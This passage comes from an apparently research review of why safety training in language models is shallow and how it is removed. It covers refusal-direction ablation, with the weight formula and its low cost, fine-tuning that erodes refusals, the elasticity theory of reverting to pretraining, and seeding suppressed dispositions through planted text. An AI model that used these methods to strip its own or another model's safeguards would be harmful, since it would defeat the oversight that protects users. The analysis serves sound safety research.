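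Ordinary training methods seem to produce shallow alignment. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal gives the grader almost no harmful continuations to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result from the gradients. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so later tokens contribute little to the weight updates. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds a stronger training signal at early tokens, but attributes it partly to their influence on everything that follows.

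Other training methods can affect more of the reply. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 to 9.0, from 3.3 with standard preference training. But in October, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described the alignment of current models as shallow.

Extending safety training beyond the first few tokens of a response does not by itself make it hard to remove. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. This cut the success rate of an attack that supplies the first five tokens of a harmful answer from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still made the model comply with harmful requests, although the effect was smaller in several cases.

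### A direction for refusal

Inside the model, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's activations, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed a difference between averages,

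r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

They called r the refusal direction. When they erased the part of the activations that lay along r, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added r during harmless requests, the models refused those too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

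The study scored replies in two ways. The refusal score recorded whether a reply contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score recorded whether Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled the reply safe.

Making the same change permanently in the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing. It did little harm to general ability. The altered Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on MMLU, against 79.9 per cent for the original. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently across models, and for Llama-3 70B they fell from 61.8 to 59.5 per cent. Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

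A single direction did not fully account for refusal. On 159 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time on Llama-2 7B without the model's default system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later identified cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Refusal still depends on very few directions compared with the thousands available.

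It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. In 2025 work that *Minionese* (2026) reviews, Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal and found that a model could still register a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppressed its refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still recognise harm.

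### Toxic features that stay in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) traced how preference training suppresses toxic language that a model learned in pretraining. The study used GPT-2 medium, a small early model with 24 layers, and did not examine refusals.

Part of each layer works like a large set of switches. Each switch has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the current activation, the layer adds up

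σ(x · k) v

over all the switches, where σ is a function that gives a value close to zero when x and k don't match. A good match turns the switch on, and its value vector then makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's activations, and used it to find value vectors that promoted insults and obscenities.

They next applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average score from an automatic toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic vectors hardly changed, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

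Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic keys, which left the switches in place but turned off. To check this, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic key vectors ten times larger, so that the activations matched them again. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the original level, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse than before.

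This is a clear but narrow case of a pretrained behaviour surviving the training meant to suppress it. GPT-2 medium is not an assistant, and a preference for swear words is much simpler than a tendency to deceive developers. The researchers brought the old behaviour back by locating the toxic vectors and amplifying them. Ordinary fine-tuning does not target those vectors, so the experiment does not show that the behaviour returns without deliberate intervention.

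### Curvature and the fourth-power law

These findings don't fully explain why training on harmless data disrupts refusals. If safety depends on a few directions among billions of weights, training on school mathematics should almost never affect them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

They define the safety score u(θ) of a model with weights θ as the average log probability it gives to ideal safe answers. The safety loss Δu is the fall in that score after fine-tuning. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss is approximately

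Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, calculated on safe answers. It measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. A direction has high curvature if a small step along it causes a large loss. The formula assumes, as an idealisation, that the model's safety behaviour is optimal before fine-tuning begins.

If a model has n weights and only d sensitive directions, a random step has about d/n of its squared length in the sensitive region. With 1,000 sensitive directions and seven billion weights, that is one part in seven million. Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning does much more damage than this because its path through the space of weights bends. Their result needs three conditions:

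1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all the curvature lies in a small number of directions, each with curvature of at least λ.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first updates are almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so they hardly affect safety.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights change, the gradient of the fine-tuning task turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

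Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the start, and let t be training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by their size. Early in training the weights have moved by about

−t g + ½ t² (∇g) g,

where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. By the second condition, the first term almost misses the sensitive region. By the third, the second term enters it, so the distance travelled into that region grows in proportion to γt². The loss grows with the square of that distance and with the curvature, which makes it at least of the order of

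λ (γt²)² = λγ²t⁴.

If the loss follows this law, doubling the number of steps at a fixed step size multiplies the loss by 2⁴ = 16, so a loss of 0.01 after 50 steps would become 0.16 after 100. If the updates had pointed into the sensitive region from the start, as they might with openly harmful data, the distance would grow in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t². Doubling the steps would then multiply the loss by only 4. The fourth-power curve stays low for longer and then climbs steeply, which could explain why refusals sometimes seem intact and then fail within a few updates.

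The law is a lower bound for the early part of training, and the factor of 16 is exact only if the initial overlap is negligible. The law also applies to log probabilities, while most experiments report the share of harmful replies, which need not rise in the same way and can't exceed 100 per cent.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B assistants. They found that a few directions did dominate the curvature. Using seven training datasets, they also measured how much of each final weight change lay in those directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was generally greater for the datasets that did more damage, although it did not identify a damaging selection of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly predict the damage.

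The main experiments did not test the fourth power, and calculating the curvature coupling for models of this size would have required too much computation. The low-rank condition has direct support, but the bending path, the new part of the theory, is still mostly a derivation. The results also varied considerably between models. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised the mean harmfulness grade from 1.24 to 3.42 out of 5 for Qwen, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama.

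### Routing in the last layers

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) locates the damage from benign fine-tuning near the model's output. It proposes that the model recognises harmful content in its earlier layers and that safety training teaches it to route this recognition to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning would then disrupt the routing but leave the recognition intact.

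Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful replies from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. The same fine-tuning raised it from zero to 59.6 per cent in a version that had extra training on 10,000 refusals. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the standard model at 2.4 per cent. The training method can matter more than the number of examples, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues saw so little damage from Alpaca in the same model.

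The damage was less selective than the routing account suggests. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent in the full fine-tuning run, so the model also lost general ability. The damage was more selective in Qwen2.5-7B, whose share of harmful replies rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7.

Guo and colleagues also measured curvature, and their results do not fit well with the theory that the safety region is sharply curved. Training on refusals lowered the highest curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After benign fine-tuning, curvature in part of the final layer rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 in a similar test on science questions.

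The sharpening could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The curvature estimate uses gradients on refusals from the training set. These gradients are small when a model already gives those refusals a high probability, and larger when it has stopped refusing.

The researchers ran two further tests on the activations. In the first, they decoded each layer's activations as if they were the model's final output. Words that begin a refusal still gained support through the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned model, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more. In the second, they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal. The method almost guarantees a figure this high, because the model calculates its next word directly from the final layer's activations.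 The first test is therefore better evidence that the refusal signal survives.

The damage was also easy to repair. After a model was fine-tuned on 100 benign examples, training it on ten safety examples brought the share of harmful replies back to zero. After 5,000 benign examples, fifty safety examples were enough. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports recovery from a single example and finds that different safety examples change the weights in almost the same direction. Recovery from so few examples suggests that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though the evidence would be stronger if a base model trained on the same ten examples did worse.

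Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful replies from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one damaged model, which Guo and colleagues take as further evidence that its safety training was preserved. But a refusal opening also made the Llama-2 and Gemma base models, which had no safety training, look safe in 2024.

### Whether safety has a region of its own

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no separate region for safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. If there were such a region, a provider could protect safety by blocking any update that entered it.

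The directions in which post-training had changed the weights most were extracted from the difference between each assistant's weights and its base model's. Updates along these directions had larger effects than updates along random ones, but this was true of both useful and harmful learning.

They then trained models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful examples, and tried to filter the harmful part out of the resulting update. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the unfiltered update raised mathematics accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent and the mean harmfulness grade from 1.30 to 1.96. Filtering out half of the directions lowered accuracy to 75 per cent and the grade to 1.60, which removed most of the accuracy gain but only about half of the increase in harmfulness.

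A third test scored the overlap between the main directions of different updates, from 0 for unrelated sets of directions to 1 for identical ones. The strongest overlap was between useful and harmful updates, except in models that the researchers had trained specifically on safe answers, where it was between useful and safety updates. If safety had its own region, safety training and harmful fine-tuning would both act there, in opposite ways, so their updates should have overlapped most.

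This is a problem for defences that block changes to part of the weights, such as the one in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), which allows updates only in directions that should leave the model's outputs on harmful prompts unchanged. Springer and colleagues have a different objection to protecting a fixed region of the weights. They expect the sensitive region to move during training.

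The overlap also raises a difficulty for the fourth-power law. If ordinary learning and safety training use many of the same directions, the first updates may not be at right angles to the sensitive region. In that case, fine-tuning would still damage safety, but it would move the weights in sensitive directions from the start, and the loss would grow with the square of training time.

Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations, where harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped. They compared the directions that dominate the activations for each kind of prompt. Their finding is compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, because two groups of prompts can share their dominant directions and still differ consistently along one minor direction.

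Arditi and colleagues also measured activations at a different point, the end of the prompt, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured them at the last generated token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the signal of harmfulness is clear at the markers that introduce the assistant's turn and much weaker at the last generated token. So a small component of the activations can control refusal even if no separate block of weights produces it.

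### What takes the place of refusal

The accounts differ on geometry, but they mostly support the same view of how safety training is removed. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely largely by changing how replies begin, so a later update only has to make the model begin by complying instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning, and the benign fine-tuning that damages safety, as using different data to teach the same shift from refusal to compliance.

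The seeding argument requires planted dispositions to be suppressed, not erased. This evidence does not fully settle whether they are, because it concerns only refusals and toxic language. No experiment here tested whether removing refusals brings back a planted tendency, such as deceiving developers, that the model had been trained to suppress.

The mechanism also doesn't determine what the model does instead of refusing. That depends on the rest of its post-training, which is still there, and on the habits it learns from the new data. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction did not change a model's chat personality or its behaviour outside refusal. We would expect this if refusal were controlled fairly separately from the assistant's other dispositions. A broader return to pretrained behaviour would need a force that acts on the whole model,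 which is what a theory based on data compression proposes.

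## The theory that fine-tuned models return to their pretraining distribution

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when later training disturbs a fine-tuned model, the model tends to move back towards the distribution of text it learned in pretraining, like a stretched spring. The paper calls this property elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution during alignment training. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction. The more thoroughly the model was aligned, the faster it tends to return.

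Elasticity would support most of the seeding argument, because it applies to everything a model learned in pretraining, not only to refusals. Tice and colleagues cite it as a reason early tendencies may be hard to overwrite, but they found no reversion when they trained their own models further on harmless data.

Under the formal definition, a model aligned on one dataset is elastic if some simple procedure, using a far smaller dataset, can bring it back to within a small fixed distance of the model before alignment. A model that has lost its refusals doesn't meet this definition unless its outputs are also close to those of the model before alignment.

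### Prediction as compression

Ji and colleagues measure that distance by how well a model compresses text. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, by giving likely text a short code. One method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes next, divides that part the same way, and repeats this until the text ends.

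In an example from Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, the first letter is A, which the model gives a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The next letter, I, has a probability of 0.6 and shrinks it to the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36. The width is now 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, the probability of the two letters together. A narrower interval takes more binary digits to identify, and the code for a whole text needs about

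−Σ log₂ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) bits.

A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The total number of bits for a text is the same sum that pretraining reduces, apart from the base of the logarithm. Training a model on a text is therefore the same task as teaching it to compress that text.

The compression rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, so lower is better. On one gigabyte of Wikipedia, Delétang and colleagues measured 8.9 per cent for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32.3 per cent for gzip, a common compression program. The Llama figure excludes the size of the model, which is many times larger than the text. Ji and colleagues also exclude it because they use the rate only to measure how well a model fits a dataset.

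### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns a simplified model. Ji and colleagues represent every text as a string of zeros and ones and arrange the possible strings in a branching tree, where each branch is labeled with its share of the data. The model reproduces these shares exactly down to some depth and has no information about the branches below it. If it is trained on several datasets, it reproduces the average of their shares, weighted by dataset size.

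For a dataset i, let γᵢ be the compression rate. The normalised compression rate is

gᵢ = log M − γᵢ,

where M is the number of endpoints in the part of the tree that the model knows. The term log M is the code length if all endpoints are equally likely, so gᵢ is roughly the saving compared with a model that has learned nothing. With 1,024 endpoints and an average code of 6 bits, the saving is 10 − 6 = 4 bits.

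Now take three datasets: pretraining data (1), alignment data (2), and a small amount of later fine-tuning data (3), which Ji and colleagues call the perturbation. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data, and l the size of the perturbation divided by that of the alignment data. For very large k and very small l, the theorem states that

dg₂/dl = Θ(k · dg₁/dl).

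The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow at the same rate, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation degrades the fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as it degrades the fit to the pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues trained their model on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised post-training, which makes k about 137. If a little fine-tuning added 0.001 bits per token to the encoded length of pretraining text, it would add about 0.14 bits per token to that of alignment text. The theorem doesn't specify whether to count all the supervised post-training data as alignment data or only the safety conversations. If only the safety conversations count, at roughly 280 million tokens, k is nearly 2,000 and the increase is about 2 bits per token.

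The theorem gives only an order of growth, so this calculation is not a forecast. The hidden constant in the proof is about 1/α², where α is a parameter that describes how the data is distributed. The proof assumes that α is large, and if α were 3, the ratio would fall from 137 to about 15. The theorem also compares two rates without giving either of them, so it doesn't show how many examples it takes to undo a model's alignment.

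Ji and colleagues liken the result to Hooke's law. When two springs hang end to end, the same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Stiffness represents the amount of data, so the pretraining spring barely stretches while the alignment spring stretches a long way.

### Where the theorem goes wrong

A lower compression rate means a better fit, so by the formula above a higher gᵢ also means a better fit. Ji and colleagues nevertheless describe smaller values of gᵢ as better. Their theorem also states that both g₁ and g₂ rise with the perturbation, which they interpret as damage, although by their formula both increases would be improvements.

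In fact the two can't move in the same direction. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average code lengths per token for the pretraining and alignment data. A model trained to the optimum on both together minimises the total, kL₁ + L₂. Close to a minimum, a small step leaves the total unchanged to a first approximation, so

kΔL₁ + ΔL₂ = 0, which gives ΔL₂ = −kΔL₁.

The fit to the alignment data does change k times as fast, but in the opposite direction. The proof does not show this because it drops x₂ from kx₁ + x₂ at a point where x₂ is as large as the quantity being calculated.

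The corrected relation preserves part of the idea, since new data that worsens the fit to the alignment data slightly improves the fit to the pretraining data, moving the model back towards pretraining. But the direction depends on the new data. A few more safety examples, also a small perturbation, would improve the fit to the alignment data. Ji and colleagues assume that the three datasets are statistically independent. Under that assumption, unrelated data also slightly improves the fit to the alignment data in the corrected calculation, because it dilutes the peculiarities of the pretraining data, which don't help predict alignment text.

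More basically, the theorem assumes that the model compresses all the data jointly, but real training is sequential. The formula has no term for order, so a model trained on its alignment data first and its pretraining data last would have the same k. Real models are trained on the alignment data late, so they fit it much more closely than its share of the total would suggest and end up far from the joint minimum that the argument requires. Each fine-tuning update depends on the current weights and the new examples, not on the pretraining data, so any pull towards pretraining has to come from the weights that pretraining left behind. The theorem doesn't describe how that would work.

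The assumption about the data is also doubtful. Ji and colleagues assume that probability is spread over the endpoints of the tree according to a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset. A small shape parameter, α, would concentrate much of the probability on a few endpoints, which is plausible for language, but the proof assumes a large α, which makes the endpoints nearly equal in probability. At α = 10, the standard deviation is only about 11 per cent of the mean. A set of refusals and a crawl of the web are also unlikely to share those parameters. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

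The paper's project page at Peking University gives another version, in which the alignment data and the perturbation each resemble a part of the pretraining data. This is more realistic because the web contains both polite refusals and instructions for crimes. In this version, the model still trains on all the data at once.

### Tests of resistance

The experiments don't depend on the proof, so elasticity could be real even though the theorem fails. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA, and the safe answers in BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe replies. They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and used each checkpoint to generate answers to held-out prompts.

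They then trained an earlier checkpoint on the answers of a later one, which they call forward alignment, and a later checkpoint on the answers of an earlier one, which they call inverse alignment. If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier and give a lower training loss. The table shows the losses for the first and third checkpoints, which are the furthest apart.

| Data | Llama2-7B, inverse / forward | Llama2-13B, inverse / forward | Llama3-8B, inverse / forward |
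|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails, safe answers | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

The inverse loss was lower in all nine of these comparisons and in all 18 between neighbouring checkpoints. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, and Ji and colleagues give no margins of error. For the two Llama 2 models, the gap was smallest on the safety data, where the theory matters most, at 1 per cent for the smaller model and 5 per cent for the larger.

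A consistent gap is still weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the two directions use different target answers. If the earlier checkpoint wrote plainer or more repetitive answers, they would be easier to predict, and the inverse loss would be lower even without such a pull. Scoring both sets of answers with an unrelated model would have been a simple check. The comparison also leaves out the base model, since even the first checkpoint has had a third of the fine-tuning.

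### Tests of rebound

The rebound tests used Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B. In one task, the models continued IMDb film reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a classifier counted the positive continuations. In the other, the models answered questions from BeaverTails, and a scoring model rated the safety of each answer. Ji and colleagues first trained each base model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then trained the resulting models on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative or unsafe ones.

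Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but those scores fell faster before levelling off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast early fall to rebound when the model is far from its pretrained distribution, and the later levelling off to resistance when it is close.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Among checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining, the later ones showed the same pattern. The trend also appeared in further runs on the film reviews, both among checkpoints from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens and when DPO replaced supervised training in the second stage. Qwen1.5 with 72 billion parameters showed elasticity too.

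The trend with pretraining volume fits the theory, since more pretraining data means a larger k. The trend with model size doesn't follow from the theorem, because k doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Both trends may have a simpler explanation. Larger models and models with more pretraining generally learn more from each example, so they would learn the negative data sooner and have less left to learn afterwards.

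The same objection applies to the main result. The second stage trained the models directly on unsafe answers, which could by itself explain why they became unsafe. The scores would level off whether the models were nearing their pretrained state or had simply learned the new data. If 500 negative examples bring every model to a score of 0.3, a model that starts at 0.9 will fall further than one that starts at 0.7, even if neither has any tendency to return to its pretraining distribution.

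Ji and colleagues report that, after the negative training, models with more positive training scored worse than those with less. Learning the new data would make the scores converge, but it gives no obvious reason for them to cross. Even so, a low safety score doesn't show which distribution a model has moved to. Training on unsafe answers could make a model less safe than its base model, and the experiments didn't measure how close the outputs came to those of the base model.

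The models also rebounded when one experiment reversed the order, training them on negative reviews first and positive ones second. This result is equally consistent with a pull towards a pretrained state somewhere between negative and positive, and with models following whatever data came last.

### A rival account based on sequential training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiments and proposed a theory in which the training stages follow one another. They first gave the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B some ordinary instruction training so that the models could answer questions.

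Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, and the models quickly returned to their starting safety level. When they trained models to misbehave first, a few steps of training on benign answers removed the misbehaviour just as readily. Models returned quickly however long the first stage had lasted, which gives little support to the claim that deeper alignment makes a model return faster.

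Their theory follows the probability s that the model gives an aligned answer. In supervised training, each update depends on the gap between the answers in the training data and the answers the model currently gives. Huang and colleagues split this gap in two. The part that comes from the data is the driving force, and the part that comes from the model's own probabilities is the rebound force. In the simplest case, with one-token answers that don't affect one another, the rebound force is

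−s C₊ + (1 − s) C₋.

C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different aligned answers, given that the answer is aligned, and C₋ is the same for non-aligned answers. Each is high when the model has only a few replies of that kind. Suppose s is 0.9 and the model chooses evenly between two refusals and evenly among ten harmful answers. Then C₊ = 0.5, C₋ = 0.1, and the force is −0.45 + 0.01 = −0.44. With ten equally likely refusals, C₊ falls to 0.1 and the force is only −0.08.

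This formula does not include the pretraining distribution. The rebound force pushes against whatever the model currently does most, and if the new data matches what the model already writes, the two forces cancel. On this account, a model moves away from its aligned state because the new training data differs from what it already writes, and that data determines where the model ends up.

The formula also implies that narrow safety training should be less durable. To test this, Huang and colleagues prepared four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a mixture of writing styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started at the same level of safety but lost it faster, whether they were then fine-tuned on unsafe data or on harmless Alpaca data. Huang and colleagues say the results are consistent with the theory but don't measure the forces, which they can't calculate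 for models of this size.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models had fully returned to their original state. They took Gemma-2-2B models whose safety scores had returned to the starting level and measured how well they still predicted the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, the average log probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full behavioural reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. None of the reversed models returned to the original value in any of three runs, for safety, misalignment or film reviews.

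This is the best available test of the return that elasticity requires, because the theory rests on compression, which log probability measures. Behaviour returned to its starting level, but the fit to the alignment data did not. The models also relearned the first-stage behaviour faster when retrained on it, and the longer the first stage had lasted, the faster they relearned it. A model can therefore appear as unsafe as before and still retain traces of its safety training. Huang and colleagues consider their findings compatible with some pull towards pretraining, but such a pull can't explain these traces. They stopped the reverse training once the scores matched, so longer training might have removed more of the traces.

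### Measured distances from the base model

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how far fine-tuned models were from both the pretrained and the aligned model. They ranked 15,000 harmless Dolly examples by gradient size, then fine-tuned assistants on 3,000 with large gradients, 3,000 with moderate gradients, or 3,000 chosen at random. The distances below are KL divergences. Before fine-tuning, attack success (the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer) was 2.1 per cent for Qwen and 3.2 per cent for Llama.

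| Model | Examples | Distance to pretrained model | Distance to aligned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

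In both models, fine-tuning on the most damaging examples also left the model closest to its pretrained version. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence for elasticity, and it is the most direct support the theory has. But even after the most damaging fine-tuning, Llama was still much closer to the aligned model than to the pretrained one, although attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as before. Safety can therefore fall a long way while most of the assistant's behaviour remains, which fits accounts that tie refusal to a few directions.

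The large-gradient examples might also bring a model closer to its base simply because their answers are short. These averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group, and many were one-line replies to classification questions. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to the mismatch between these short answers and the assistant's wordy style. Training on short answers removes that style, which a base model also lacks, so some of the measured movement toward the pretrained model may be a change of format.

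Bach and colleagues also looked for a pull toward the pretrained model in the weights, by comparing each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones. Examples with large gradients had slightly higher cosine similarity in parts of the final layer (0.119 against 0.104 in a Qwen model, and 0.104 against 0.102 in Llama), but there was no effect in the middle layers. These differences are small, and their sign is hard to reconcile with the theory. Training moves weights against the gradient, so a positive similarity, as the study defines it, would mean a step away from the pretrained weights. Bach and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and their method for choosing examples doesn't rely on it.

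### What elasticity would mean for seeded text

Fine-tuning often moves a model's behaviour part of the way back towards its starting point, but nobody has yet shown a general return to the pretraining distribution. Even if such a return occurred, it would not clearly favour someone who plants text on the web, because in the theory a dataset's influence on the model depends on its size. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, slightly more than all their supervised post-training data. An outsider who got 40 million tokens into the corpus would have added only a hundredth as much text as the post-training data contains. By the theorem's logic, those documents should lose their influence before the safety training does.

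If a model did return to its pretraining distribution, its behavior would reflect the pretraining data as a whole, of which the planted text is a tiny part. Planted text might still matter on a subject that few other documents discuss, because it would make up a larger share of the text on that subject.

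## What a model becomes once its safety training is removed

Removing safety training can produce at least three kinds of model, and people use words such as "unaligned" and "uncensored" for all of them:

- an assistant that behaves as before but no longer refuses
- a text predictor that continues a passage, as a base model would, instead of answering
- an assistant with a new and harmful character, which gives malicious answers to people who asked for nothing harmful

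A model that became a text predictor would be the clearest case of reversion, meaning a return towards its behaviour at the end of pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether a model that takes on a harmful character has also reverted. An assistant that only stops refusing is not evidence of reversion.

### An assistant that no longer refuses

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed refusals from six open-weight models in two ways. One was jailbreak-tuning, a form of LoRA fine-tuning. Its 5,000 examples were 98 per cent harmless book passages and 2 per cent harmful requests, worded as jailbreaks, with compliant answers. The other method needs no training. It uses the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, scaled to a length of 1 and written r, and replaces each weight matrix W that adds to the activations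 with

W′ = W − r rᵀ W.

The term r rᵀ W is the part of the matrix's output that lies along r. After the subtraction, the output has no component in that direction.

The table gives each model's refusal rate on StrongREJECT prompts and its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

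| Model | Refusals (%): original / jailbreak-tuned / direction erased | Instruction-following (%): original / jailbreak-tuned / direction erased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.4 / 24.6 / 38.7 | 86.8 / 54.7 / 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.4 / 24.9 / 9.9 | 79.9 / 30.9 / 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 / 50.8 / 22.4 | 54.6 / 27.6 / 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.2 / 34.8 / 70.6 | 38.0 / 37.4 / 38.5 |
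| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4 / 21.7 / 26.2 | 64.3 / 35.9 / 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3 / 28.8 / 26.5 | 73.5 / 31.9 / 76.5 |

Erasing the direction removed more refusals in three of the six models, and jailbreak-tuning removed more in the other three. But jailbreak-tuning did much more damage to the models' other abilities. It lowered instruction-following by 27 to 49 points in five of the six models, while erasure changed it by at most three points. Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, scores fell by an average of 2.2 per cent after erasure and 13.4 per cent after jailbreak-tuning. The jailbreak-tuned models also made things up more often. When they summarised council meetings, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41.2 points, whereas after erasure it fell by 1.7.

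The models with the direction erased were also more useful to an attacker. Halloran had each model write jailbreaks against two other models. Erasing the direction raised the jailbreaks' success rate in all twelve pairings, while jailbreak-tuning lowered it in six.

These results compare two particular recipes, so they don't show that fine-tuning always does more damage than erasure. Fine-tuning on 4,900 book passages trains a model extensively to continue prose but not to follow instructions. Some of the jailbreak-tuned models may therefore have become more like base models for reasons that have little to do with their refusals. The Qwen2.5-14B row is also hard to interpret, because Halloran lists the model as instruction-tuned but gives the name of the base version.

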